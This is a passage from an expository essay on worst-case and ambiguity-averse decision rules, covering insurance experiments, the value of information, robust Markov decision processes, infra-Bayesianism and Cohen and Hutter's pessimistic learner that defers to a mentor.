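Not knowing the failure rate therefore reduced purchases by almost as much as introducing a known risk of failure, although the estimate for the unknown rate is less certain ($p = 0.062$). The reduction was larger among participants who had avoided ambiguous lotteries in an earlier task. Biener and colleagues point out that ambiguity aversion and a belief that the insurer was unreliable would lead to the same choices. A participant who strictly followed maximin would never have bought the insurance with an unknown failure rate, because every ball in the second bag might have meant no payment. Most participants bought it, so they were less pessimistic than maximin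 requires.

The effect hardly changed over the six rounds. Participants learned something from their own claims but largely ignored what happened to other people, even though they could talk after the first round.

Distrust also reduces demand for real policies. *The demand for insurance under limited trust* reports a randomised trial that offered health insurance to tea farmers in Kenya. Farmers with little trust bought less, as did more risk-averse farmers. A policy that may not pay out is itself risky, so it can deter the risk-averse people who would normally find insurance more attractive.

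Many small farmers can buy only index insurance, which pays when a measure such as rainfall drops below a set level, whatever happens on the individual farm. A farmer can lose her crop and receive nothing because enough rain fell at the weather station. In field experiments with cotton farmers in Mali, Elabed and Carter (*Compound-risk Aversion, Ambiguity and the Willingness to Pay for Microinsurance*) found that 57 percent disliked such two-stage gambles, in which one chance event determines the loss and another determines the payment.

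Belissa, Lensink and van Asseldonk (2020), in *Risk and ambiguity aversion behavior in index-based insurance uptake decisions*, compared 596 Ethiopian households that had bought index insurance with 543 that had not. Satellite images of vegetation determined when the insurance paid out. To measure ambiguity aversion, the researchers offered farmers a version of the two-urn bet, with coloured pens in bags and a prize of 20 birr.

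Farmers who were more risk-averse were more likely to have bought the insurance and bought it sooner, while those who were more ambiguity-averse were less likely to have bought it and bought it later. The effect of ambiguity aversion weakened as farmers gained experience with the product. This did not happen in the Philippine experiment, perhaps because participants learned less from six rounds of a game than these farmers did from several years of real harvests.

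Doubts about insurance can also keep farmers from trying new crops. In *Ambiguity aversion decreases the impact of partial insurance*, Bryan (2018) argues that ambiguity-averse farmers struggle to tell whether a contract such as rainfall insurance reduces their risk, especially when they are also unsure how a new crop or method will perform. Such insurance should therefore do less to persuade them to adopt the new crop or method. Data from two randomised trials in Malawi and Kenya fit this prediction, and Bryan argues that the lost income may be substantial. However, as Biener and colleagues note, his evidence comes from comparing ambiguity-averse farmers with others, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

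## Paying to learn, settling early and refusing information

The mill owner can prepare for a flood without finding out how safe the dam is. She could also try to end the uncertainty by hiring an engineer to inspect the dam, selling the mill for a fixed price, or draining the reservoir. She would learn the dam's condition from an inspection, while a sale would pass the risk to the buyer and draining the reservoir would make the dam's condition irrelevant. Only draining the reservoir is control-seeking, and it may be the hardest of the three to undo.

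### What an answer is worth

The farmer on the river had to choose between waiting, storing water and building a dam before she knew whether the landowner would divert the river. Suppose an informant offers to tell her first. If the landowner will leave the river alone, she waits and earns 10. If he will divert it, she builds the dam and earns 6. An expected-value farmer who puts the chance of diversion at 10 percent would expect to earn 9.6 with the answer and 9.2 without it, so she would pay up to 0.4 for it. A maximin farmer would pay nothing, because the dam already guarantees her 6, and her worst case with the answer is also 6.

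Now suppose she can't build a dam. The landowner will send the water down either an eastern or a western channel, and she has time to dig only one ditch. The right ditch earns her 10 and the wrong one 2. Both ditches have a worst case of 2, so a maximin farmer would pay up to 8 to learn which channel he will use. An expected-value farmer who is 90 percent sure of the eastern channel would pay at most 0.8, and at even odds she would pay at most 4. The maximin farmer's limit drops to 4 if she is willing to choose the ditch by coin toss, since that guarantees her an average of 6 whichever channel he uses.

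In general, the most a maximin agent would pay to learn which model is true is

$$\min_{\nu \in M}\max_{\pi} V(\pi,\nu) \;-\; \max_{\pi}\min_{\nu \in M} V(\pi,\nu).$$

The first term is her guaranteed value if she learns the model before choosing a plan, and the second is her guaranteed value if she doesn't. If it makes no difference whether she or nature moves first, the two terms are equal and she pays nothing. She pays most when every plan does badly under some model, but she could choose a good plan for each model if she knew it was true.

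A year before the paper on self-insurance and self-protection, Snow found that information that resolves ambiguity is worth more to people who are more averse to ambiguity. Similarly, the consumers studied by Luo and colleagues would give up about 15 percent of their initial wealth to remove model uncertainty. But the farmer who can build a dam is as averse to ambiguity as anyone can be, and she would pay nothing to learn what the landowner will do. Her pessimism makes her want protection from the worst case, and the dam provides it whether or not she has that information.

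### How long to keep looking

Evidence often arrives gradually and costs something to collect. Epstein and Ji (2017), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, studied a maximin agent who can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either of two urns. One urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls. She is certain that the other is either 62.5 or 37.5 percent red, but can give only a range for the probability that it is mostly red. Before she bets, she can watch a noisy signal of the second urn's composition for as long as she likes, at a fixed cost per unit of time.

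Their formulas give the results below if the prize is worth 1, watching costs 0.001 per unit of time, and the signal's noise has a standard deviation of 1 over one unit of time.

| Probability that the second urn is mostly red | Average time spent watching | Chance of picking its more common colour |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 percent | 33 | 83 percent |
| 40 to 60 percent | 39 | 85 percent |
| 30 to 70 percent | 42 | 86 percent |
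| 28 to 72 percent | 0 | Bets on the half-and-half urn |

More ambiguity makes her watch for longer, up to a threshold past which she refuses to watch at all. In her worst case, the signal is as uninformative as it can be. If the evidence so far points to red, she predicts the next observations by updating the starting belief in her range that gave blue the highest probability, so she expects weaker support for red than she would under any other belief in the range. She therefore expects to need a long time to learn anything useful. With a wider range, she also needs stronger evidence before she will bet on the second urn, so a brief look is unlikely to change her choice. In Epstein and Ji's own example, where watching costs ten times as much, she refuses once the range is about 5 percentage points wide. They suggest that this could explain why some people in an experiment by Trautmann and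 Zeckhauser passed up chances to learn about an ambiguous urn, even though learning cost them no money.

A central bank can also learn by experimenting with its policy. In *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005) gave a policymaker two models of the economy, only one of which allows it to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. The policymaker has a reason to try policies that would reveal which model is right. The researchers isolated this motive by comparing the policymaker with one that learns from events but doesn't experiment.

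In a sequel, *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Experimentation* (Hansen, Cogley, Colacito and colleagues, 2008), the policymaker distrusts its two models and the probabilities it assigns to them. These two kinds of distrust affect its decisions differently, so worst-case planning has no single effect on experimentation.

Even doubt about a single probability can make a worst-case bank more willing than an expected-value bank to investigate dangers and less willing to investigate opportunities. Suppose an experiment causes a loss of 1 and would let the bank avoid a loss of 8 if the trade-off between inflation and unemployment exists. An expected-value bank that thinks the trade-off is 10 percent likely doesn't run the experiment, because it would save only 0.8 on average. A worst-case bank that can't rule out 30 percent does run it, because at that probability it would save 2.4 on average. Now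 suppose the experiment would instead let the bank gain 8, and the bank's best guess at the chance of that gain is 20 percent. The expected-value bank runs it for an average gain of 1.6, but a worst-case bank that can't rule out a 5 percent chance doesn't, because it counts on an average gain of only 0.4.

### Refusing a free report

A maximin agent may even pay to avoid information. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin, and then a second coin that could be biased to any degree. The agent can take $40 or bet on the first coin, winning $100 if it landed heads. The bet wins with probability 0.5 however biased the second coin is, so she values it at $50 and takes the bet.

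Now suppose that, before she chooses, a witness tells her whether the two coins match. Write $q$ for the second coin's chance of heads. The coins are both heads with probability $0.5q$ and both tails with probability $0.5(1-q)$, so

$$P(\text{first coin heads} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.5\,q}{0.5\,q + 0.5\,(1-q)} = q,$$

and if they don't match, the probability is $1-q$. She thinks $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1, so after either report her chance of winning could also be anything from 0 to 1. She now values the bet at nothing and takes the $40. Because she can foresee this before the witness speaks, she would pay up to $10 to keep him quiet.

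Statisticians call this widening of the range "dilation". The witness's report would be useful to somebody who knew the second coin's bias, but for this agent it only links a coin whose odds she knows to one whose odds she doesn't. An expected-value agent who considers every $q$ equally likely still gives the first coin a 0.5 chance of heads after either report, so she bets as before and loses nothing by hearing it.

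In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern describe a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. The doctor knows that tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but not which ones or by how much. If two thirds of such patients have flu, a doctor who ignores the address and always treats for flu is wrong a third of the time. If she instead applies maximin after learning the address, she must allow for any probability of flu. Her best choice by that rule is to pick a treatment at random, which makes her wrong half the time.

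They prove that ignoring the information is a maximin plan when the agent knows the overall odds but nothing about how the information relates to them. If the doctor knew something about the pattern of disease across the city, the address could be worth using. By contrast, a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good implies that an agent with a single prior should never expect to do better by ignoring free information.

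### Plans that the agent will abandon

Before the witness speaks, the agent's best plan is to bet regardless of what he says. Once he has spoken, she no longer wants to bet, even though she has heard nothing unexpected. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, and it arises because the worst case changes once she hears the report. The worst value of $q$ is 0 after a match and 1 after a mismatch. When she plans in advance, the same $q$ applies to both reports, and any value that makes the bet worse after one report makes it better after the other.

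Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, attribute the conflict to a confusion between two games. In one, nature picks a model before the report arrives, and the agent should stick to her original plan. In the other, nature picks after hearing the report, which may help nature more than the agent. If the second coin's bias is fixed before the toss, the first game seems to describe the situation better. The agent could then bind herself to the plan, for example by placing the bet before the witness speaks.

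Another way to make the plan consistent is to enlarge the model set. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed using "rectangular" sets, which contain every combination of a belief about which report will arrive with beliefs about what would follow from each report. In the coin example, the enlarged set includes a model in which $q$ is 0 after a match and 1 after a mismatch. Under that model the first coin never lands heads, so the bet is worthless from the start, and the agent plans to take the $40 and does so. Her plan is now consistent, but she no longer treats a fair coin as fair. Epstein and Ji used a rectangular set for the agent who watches the urn.

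In a third approach, the agent plans around the inconsistency instead of removing it. In *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (2019), the agent treats her future selves as other players in a game and chooses what to do today given how they will act. Such an agent would pay to silence the witness. Epstein and Ji object that nobody should recommend a decision rule that makes people scheme against their future selves.

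*Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) studies how this kind of agent gathers evidence before an irreversible choice. Suppose the head of a drug company must eventually launch a drug or drop it. The right decision is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, and testing costs 1 a year. If the drug works, tests will prove it after a year on average. If it doesn't, they will never prove anything. A manager who maximizes expected value would drop the drug once the chance that it works fell to 10 percent.

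Suppose a maximin manager initially puts the chance that a drug works between 50 and 75 percent. At first, her worst case is that the drug is useless and testing wastes money, so she plans as if the chance is 50 percent and intends to give up after 2.2 years without proof. By then, her range has fallen to 10 to 25 percent, and her worst case has become dropping a drug that works. She now plans as if the chance is 25 percent and wants to test for up to another 1.1 years.

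Auster and colleagues found that a manager who foresees this may stop much earlier than an expected-value manager would, because she expects to continue too long otherwise. She stops at a random time to hedge between the two worst cases. Greater ambiguity makes her more reluctant to stop later, which gives her more reason to stop early. The same dislike of ambiguity can therefore lead to either years of indecision or a hasty, irreversible choice.

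### Taking the first decent offer

An unemployed worker faces a simpler version of this choice. She can accept a wage she knows or keep looking for a better one. Nishimura and Ozaki showed that her reservation wage, the lowest offer she would accept, rises when she faces more risk and falls when she faces more ambiguity.

Suppose a job seeker receives one offer each period, keeps any job she accepts, has an income of 20 while she looks, and has a discount factor of 0.9. If she knows that offers are spread evenly between 40 and 60, her reservation wage, the lowest she will accept, is 48.7. If she knows they are spread evenly between 30 and 70, the average offer is the same but her reservation wage rises to 52.9. She can turn down the worse offers, so the wider spread mainly gives her a chance of better ones.

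Suppose offers again range from 40 to 60, but she fears that up to half of them could follow some other pattern within those limits. In the worst case, half of all offers are for 40. Waiting is then less attractive, so her reservation wage falls to 45.1. If she knows only the limits, she takes the first offer.

Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki (2011), in *An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Knightian Uncertainty*, tested the prediction in a laboratory, with points in place of wages. Participants who didn't know the distribution of points searched for less time on average than those who did, and accepted lower offers.

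### Irreversible steps

In a later paper, Nishimura and Ozaki found that ambiguity delays irreversible investment, which seems to contradict their result on job search. Miao and Wang (2004; journal version 2011) reconciled the two results in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* by distinguishing steps that end the ambiguity from steps that don't. A worker who takes a job knows what it pays, but an investor may still be uncertain after she has committed her money.

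In one of their examples, a maximin investor settles earlier than an expected-value investor. The investor can pay 145 for a project whose value is 100 today and will rise or fall by half in each of the next two periods. Her discount factor is 0.2, and she receives the project's current value whenever she invests. If the value rises to 150 in the first period, she can invest immediately and gain 5, or wait and gain 80 if it rises again to 225. An expected-value investor who thinks a second rise is as likely as not values waiting at $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 80 = 8$, so she waits. A maximin investor who can't rule out that the probability of a second rise is only 25 percent values waiting at $0.2 \times 0.25 \times 80 = 4$, so she invests immediately.

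The effect can reverse when the project's profits remain uncertain after the investor commits. Suppose a factory costs 95 and earns a profit each period that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. The investor sees the current period's profit before deciding, and her discount factor is 0.9. If she trusts these figures, then by Miao and Wang's formula she invests once the current profit reaches 13.8. If she fears that a tenth of future profits could be zero, she waits for 16.5. If she fears that a fifth could be zero, she never invests. Her doubts make waiting less attractive, but they reduce the value of owning the factory even more.

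Miao and Wang found the same division in a firm's decision whether to close. Ambiguity about future profits makes the firm close sooner if it knows what it will receive for its assets. If that amount is also ambiguous, the firm may stay open longer, depending on which ambiguity is stronger.

These results weaken the common argument that an agent should delay irreversible action because it may learn something that changes its mind. Under an expected-value rule, more risk usually makes the option to wait more valuable. A maximin agent values the option less as its ambiguity grows, because it plans for the futures in which waiting does not help. In Miao and Wang's examples, an agent that knows only the limits of future conditions gives the option no value, so it acts as soon as the irreversible step's worst-case value exceeds its cost.

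A pessimistic agent may therefore take a drastic step while an expected-value agent is still gathering information. If the mill owner is sure how she would fare with an empty reservoir, her doubts about the dam are a reason to drain the reservoir now instead of waiting for the engineer. But pessimism may make her wait longer than an expected-value owner would if she can't tell what draining it would do to the valley.

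## How the choice of feared models decides the answer

An agent can't act on "assume the worst" until somebody decides what could happen. Suppose a town council can drain the reservoir above the town or leave it full. In an ordinary year a full reservoir is worth 10 and an empty one 4, because the mills and fisheries need the water. The council can imagine two disasters, each worth −100. The full reservoir might burst its dam, or draining it might loosen the valley's slopes and bury the town.

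Under maximin, the council should drain the reservoir if it fears only a burst dam, and leave the water alone if it fears only a landslide. If it can rule out neither, both plans have a worst case of −100, so they tie. A trivial detail can then decide between them, as it did for the farmer who built a dam to save a shed.

The tie arises because the council's set includes models in which each disaster is certain. Suppose engineers can show that the chance of a burst is at most 5 percent and the chance of a landslide at most 1 percent. A full reservoir is then worth 4.5 in the worst case and an empty one 2.96, so the council leaves it full. If the chance of a burst could be as high as 10 percent, the full reservoir's worst case falls to −1 and the council drains it. The council needs limits on how likely each disaster is before it can use maximin to choose, and a list of conceivable disasters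 doesn't provide them.

### The precautionary principle

Strong forms of the precautionary principle require regulators to act against a possible catastrophe without waiting for proof that it will happen. The philosopher Neil Manson objected to a version under which the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies a precaution, because the precaution might also lead to catastrophe in the long run. Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God as a precaution against damnation, has the same weakness, because God might punish people who believe only to avoid harm.

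Stephen Gardiner offered the best-known reply in 2006. He would use maximin only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would risk unacceptable outcomes by choosing an alternative. The outcomes considered must also be realistic, a condition Henry Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". If the slopes above the town are solid rock, the council can dismiss the landslide and drain the reservoir.

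This answers Manson's more fanciful catastrophes, but the council has to judge the dangers of draining and waiting by the same standard. It also needs some idea of how likely an outcome is before it can call it unrealistic, and maximin was supposed to help agents who lack that knowledge. Gardiner's defenders can fairly reply that the council doesn't need a probability to know that solid rock rarely slides. Even so, whoever decides which outcomes are realistic may have settled the choice before anyone applies maximin.

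Other philosophers doubt that any such rule can work. *There is no core to precaution* uses examples from navigation to argue that precaution is a collection of practices that no single formula captures. Martin Peterson showed that precautionary rules conflict with other plausible principles of choice. Some defenders had hoped that his results would not apply when probabilities are unavailable, but *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends them to that case.

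The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises an objection similar to Manson's about ordinary risks. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he argues that the precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". One of his examples is arsenic in drinking water, which might kill more than 100 Americans a year in the worst case. A stricter limit could also kill people, for instance if higher water bills led households to use untested private wells. Sunstein suggests that the principle seems to give guidance because people notice dangers that come easily to mind and losses relative to the status quo, but overlook the dangers of the precaution. In the terms used here, their model set leaves out the models in which the precaution fails.

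In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general but attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst case is so bad, and likely enough, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also favour eliminating it, so pessimism makes no difference to the decision. Another is that regulators cannot assign probabilities. In his earlier book, *Laws of Fear*, he finds maximin especially important when probabilities are unknown and the possible outcomes are extremely bad, and he applies this to global warming. But in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* he warns that eliminating the worst case can be very costly, prevent "miracles" or create new risks of unknown probability. The farmer who feared that her dam would burst faced a risk of this last kind.

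### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin in 1975, in a reply to John Rawls. Rawls had argued that people would use maximin to choose the principles of their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull one at home and a much better one in Chicago. She would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. If she compares only the worst outcomes, she has to take the dull job however unlikely a crash is, and she can never cross a street.

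Harsanyi assumed that she could not die if she stayed in New York. Without that assumption, death is the worst outcome of both choices, so the two jobs tie under the rule.

Harsanyi's traveller example is a strong objection to an agent that compares worst outcomes, but a much weaker one to an agent that compares worst models. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for focusing on bad scenarios. A person may be unable to assign sharp probabilities, or she may give worse outcomes extra weight even when she knows their probabilities. Harsanyi's traveller has good data on air safety, so she faces mostly risk and little ambiguity.

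Suppose the dull job is worth 1 to her, the better one 10 and death −1,000. If the chance of a crash is one in a million, flying has an expected value of about 9.999. If she cannot rule out a chance as high as one in 10,000, the worst-case expected value is still about 9.9, so a maximin traveller flies. She would stay at home only if she could not rule out a chance above about 0.9 percent. Harsanyi's objection applies again if she has no records and cannot rule out any probability of a crash from 0 to 1. He would have her form a best estimate anyway, whereas a defender of maximin would have her look for evidence that narrows the range.

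### One model for good, or a new one each time

The council and the traveller each decide once. For an agent that makes a series of decisions, the model set must also specify whether the worst case is a single model for the whole series or can be a different model at every step.

Suppose the farmer on the river is planning for two seasons. Each harvest is worth 10, or 2 if the landowner upstream diverts the river. His permit lets him divert it in only one of the two seasons, and she doesn't know which, so she considers one model for each possibility. If the worst case must follow one model for both seasons, waiting earns her 12 either way. If the worst case can switch models between seasons, it can include a diversion in both, which neither model allows, and waiting guarantees her only 4.

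A dam that protects both harvests is worth 20 before its cost. She would pay up to 8 for it if nature picks once, and up to 16 if nature can switch. So at a price of 12, she waits in the first case and builds in the second. A farmer who maximizes expected value would also wait at that price, because waiting earns 12 whatever probabilities she gives the two models.

Model sets that allow such mixing are called rectangular, like the sets Epstein and Schneider proposed to keep an agent's plans consistent. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains that the worst case can then be chosen separately for each state. The agent therefore plans for a more hostile world than any of its original models describes.

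Switching also makes learning useless. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives roughly this example. Every day for ten days, an agent walks through one of two gates, one of which leads to a prize worth 1. If nature chooses the winning gate once, the agent can toss a coin on the first day, see the result, and pick correctly from then on. If nature can choose again every day, past results don't help the agent predict the next one, so it tosses a coin each time. If nature also places the prize after seeing the agent's pick, the agent never wins.

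| When nature chooses the winning gate | Average wins the agent can guarantee | Most it would pay to control the gates |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before the first day | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Every day, before the agent picks | 5 | 5 |
| Every day, after the agent picks | 0 | 10 |

The agent starts out equally ignorant in all three cases, but the value of control rises from 0.5 to 10. In another example, from Suilen and colleagues, the agent's guaranteed reward falls from 75 to 55 if nature can see the agent's last action.

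Modellers often choose rectangular sets for convenience. Suilen and colleagues report that a plan's worst-case value can be computed in a manageable time for the usual rectangular sets, but that the problem is NP-hard in general without rectangularity, so no known method is both fast and always correct. They also cite Iyengar's result that it makes no difference whether nature chooses once or repeatedly if the doubts about every state and action are separate. An agent may therefore seek more control than its evidence justifies because its designers chose a rectangular set to make the problem solvable.

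Planning for the harsher rectangular set also lowers earnings when the feared model is not true. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compared a plan made for a rectangular set with one made for a set in which common factors link the errors in different states. Across 10,000 models drawn from the linked set, the plan for the rectangular set earned on average 97.7 percent of what the ordinary best plan earns when the baseline is right, while the plan for the linked set earned 99.9 percent.

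Grand-Clément describes a compromise, known as "lightning does not strike twice", that lets nature depart from the baseline only a fixed number of times. With a limit of one departure, the farmer's two seasons of waiting are worth 12 again. But the agent has to know how many departures have already happened, and Grand-Clément notes that it may be unable to tell from what it observes.

### A prior over sets of models

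Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, combines probabilities with worst-case planning. It is meant for agents whose world is too complicated to model exactly. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) give the example of a household robot that can predict fairly well how objects move but can describe people's behaviour only with a set of probability distributions.

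Each hypothesis is therefore a set of models, which may be precise about furniture and leave open what people will do. The agent puts a prior probability $\zeta_i$ on each hypothesis $M_i$ and takes the worst case only inside it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \zeta_i \min_{\nu \in M_i} V(\pi,\nu).$$

This rule amounts to maximising expected value when each hypothesis contains only one model, and to ordinary maximin when a single hypothesis contains all the models. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on how it divides its uncertainty between the prior over hypotheses and the sets of models within them.

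In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains why the agent shouldn't average over each set. Suppose the agent sees a sequence of zeros and ones in which the even places follow a pattern but the odd places follow none that it can model. If it wrongly assumes that the odd places are random, that mistake can stop it from learning the pattern in the even places. If it instead keeps a set of possibilities for the odd places, it is guaranteed at least the set's worst-case value as long as the truth lies somewhere in the set.

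The theory also handles the example from the previous section, in which a witness's report made a maximin agent abandon a good bet. When an observation rules out some outcomes, an agent following the theory keeps a record of what its plan would have earned in them. After the witness speaks, it still counts what the bet would have earned in the case he ruled out, so it goes ahead with the bet. Kosoy credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with an equivalent rule.

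### The meteor

A thought experiment from online discussions of infra-Bayesianism shows why the division matters. A gambler is choosing between slot machines, and a meteor might crash through the ceiling and kill her.

Suppose she gives 95 percent probability to the hypothesis that the evening will be ordinary and 5 percent to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including the meteor. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is equally terrible whichever machine she plays. It lowers the value of every machine by the same amount, so it doesn't change which one she plays. A hypothesis under which she would enjoy bliss whatever she did wouldn't change her choice either, because it too would affect every machine's value equally.

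Now suppose she puts both possibilities in one set. The meteor is then the worst case for every plan, so she chooses the plan that is best if it comes. She stops gambling and spends the evening saying goodbye.

The discussion leaves open what she would do if she could buy a rocket certain to deflect the meteor. In the table below, an ordinary evening of gambling is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the rocket costs 3.

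| Plan | No meteor | Meteor | Value with 5 percent on "anything could happen" | Value with both in one set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Say goodbye | 4 | 1 | 3.85 | 1 |
| Launch the rocket, then gamble | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If both possibilities are in one set, she launches the rocket. She would give up as much as 9 for it, because saying her goodbyes guarantees her 1. With a prior, she gambles, and would give up at most 0.5 for the rocket, which is 5 percent of what she could lose. The prior therefore limits how much she gives up for protection.

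That limit can still be high. An expected-value gambler who puts the chance of a meteor at one in 1,000 would pay only 0.01. The infra-Bayesian gambler would pay 50 times as much because she treats her whole 5 percent as if the meteor were certain. If she valued her life at a million, she would pay up to 50,000.

The rocket matters only because she trusts it to work. If "anything could happen" includes a failed rocket, she dies under that hypothesis with or without one, so she ignores it again. If she gives 4 percent to that hypothesis and 1 percent to one in which the meteor may come but the rocket works, she would give up at most 0.1 for the rocket. Her fear gives her a reason to act only if it is specific and has a reliable remedy.

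She can also become less afraid over time. If she has a hypothesis that meteors are very rare, and it keeps predicting well, it can gain weight and make the rocket less attractive. Appel and Kosoy prove that, under certain conditions, an agent can learn to do about as well as its least pessimistic true hypothesis guarantees. A gambler whose models are all in one set has no weights to shift towards the safer ones.

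Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, measured how much reward an agent can lose by planning for the worst case. Their infra-Bayesian agent chose repeatedly between two levers, which gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. In risky worlds, the better lever could also take away 1,000. The agent treated safe and risky worlds as possible without assigning probabilities to the two kinds. When 99 percent of worlds were safe, its median loss compared with the best policy was 39.6, the same as choosing the worse lever 99 times. An ordinary Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs lost 0.4. But when 99 percent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1 percent to be risky lost 609.6, while the infra-Bayesian agent lost 9.6.

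Here the agent feared a disaster caused by its own action, so pessimism made it passive. But doubts with the same structure led the gambler to launch a rocket.

### Limits on extreme hedging

Savage's rule, which minimises the largest regret, avoids some of these problems. A disaster that no plan can prevent causes no regret, so it doesn't affect the choice. The rule also breaks the council's tie sensibly. If the council leaves the reservoir full and the dam bursts, its regret is 104, because draining would have been worth 4. If it drains the reservoir and causes a landslide, its regret is 110. The council therefore leaves the reservoir full, and the chance to save a shed wouldn't change that decision.

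Minimax regret limits what the gambler pays for her rocket, but not by much. For a rocket that costs $c$, her regret is $c$ if she buys it and no meteor comes, and $10-c$ if she doesn't buy it and a meteor comes. She therefore buys it at any price below 5, however unlikely the meteor is.

Her choice can also depend on an option that she would never take. When the rocket costs 5.5, she gambles. Suppose she is also offered a bunker that would be worth 9 if the meteor came and nothing otherwise. She would regret 10 if she chose the bunker and no meteor came, so she doesn't want it. But having the option raises her largest possible regret from gambling to 9, while her largest from the rocket is still 5.5, so she now buys the rocket.

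Another approach is to give implausible models less influence. An agent can leave them out of the set, as Cohen and Hutter's learner does with models that have little support from its experience. The gambler then pays nothing for the rocket if the meteor model is left out, and up to the full value of her life if it is included. The penalty version of worst-case planning is more gradual. Before looking for the worst case, it adds an amount to the agent's value under each model that is larger for models further from the baseline. If that amount is 9.6 for the meteor model, gambling is worth 9.6 in the worst case, so she pays at most 0.4 for the rocket.

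The next table shows the most she would pay under each rule if she can't say goodbye. In the last column, everything she could lose is worth 100 times as much, but the penalty and the probabilities stay the same.

| Rule | Life worth 10 | Life worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 0.1 percent chance of a meteor | 0.01 | 1 |
| Infra-Bayesian, 5 percent on "anything could happen" | 0.5 | 50 |
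| Penalty of 9.6 on the meteor model | 0.4 | 990.4 |
| Minimax regret | 5 | 500 |
| Maximin | 10 | 1,000 |

A fixed penalty restrains her less as the stakes grow, and hardly at all when they are large. Her spending stays in proportion only if the penalty grows with the stakes, as it did in Luo and colleagues' model of saving. With a penalty of 960, she would pay at most 40 of her 1,000, the same share as before.

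## A pessimistic learner that avoids unprecedented events

Worst-case planning favours inaction when every drastic action leads to disaster in at least one of the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter found a way to build such a set of models without listing the disasters. For almost any simple event that has never happened, at least one of their agent's models predicts disaster if it happens. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic version of this agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event. This is the strongest formal argument that pessimism makes an agent passive.

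### How the agent plans and when it defers

The agent starts with a countable list of models of its environment, one of which must be true, and a prior probability for each. At every step it acts, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then keeps models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. If five models have probabilities of 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1 percent, an agent with $\beta = 0.9$ keeps the first three, and one with $\beta = 0.97$ keeps four. The agent applies maximin to these models, so a higher $\beta$ makes it more pessimistic.

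A pessimist has little reason to explore, so Cohen and Hutter give the agent a mentor, who may be a human or a computer policy that its designers trust. Before each action, the agent draws one model of the environment and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its current beliefs. It calculates how much the mentor would earn in that environment, $X$, and compares this with the best worst-case value among its own plans, $Y$. It lets the mentor choose the next action if

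$$X > Y + Z \quad \text{or} \quad Y = 0,$$

where $Z$ is a positive random number. If $Z$ is equally likely to be anything up to 2, $X$ is 0.8 and $Y$ is 0.5, the agent defers with a probability of 15 percent. If every plan has a worst case of zero, it always defers.

In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long either takes.

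### Why new events look worthless

Suppose the agent operates the gates of a reservoir that nobody has ever emptied. The agent's mentor is the engineer who used to run the gates. The proof uses a second model, $\mu_E$, that matches the true model, $\mu$, exactly until the reservoir is empty. From then on, $\mu_E$ predicts a reward of zero.

The two models agree about everything that has happened to date, so the evidence so far favours neither. If $\mu_E$ was a millionth as probable as $\mu$ at the start, it stays a millionth as probable until somebody empties the reservoir. The true model's probability is also unlikely to fall far. For example, the chance that it ever drops to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten.

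The models that the agent leaves out have a total probability below $1-\beta$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ is therefore too probable to leave out, and emptying the reservoir has a worst case of zero. If some other plan has a better worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, the mentor decides. Writing $w(\mu)$ for the prior probability of the true model and $c_E$ for the ratio of the two priors, Cohen and Hutter obtain

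$$P(\text{the agent is the first to cause } E) \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

The denominator is the prior probability of $\mu_E$. Suppose the agent has watched its mentor long enough to give the true model a probability of one half, and $c_E$ is one in a million. To keep the chance of a first emptying below 1 percent, $\beta$ has to be at least 0.999999995. The bounds for separate events add up, so covering a thousand events of similar complexity instead of one would require $1-\beta$ to be a thousand times smaller.

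The designers don't have to define the events they are worried about. In a plain-language account of the work, Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead", which nobody knows how to write as a formula. The designers only need an upper limit on how much computation it takes to recognise such an event, and more complex events need a higher $\beta$.

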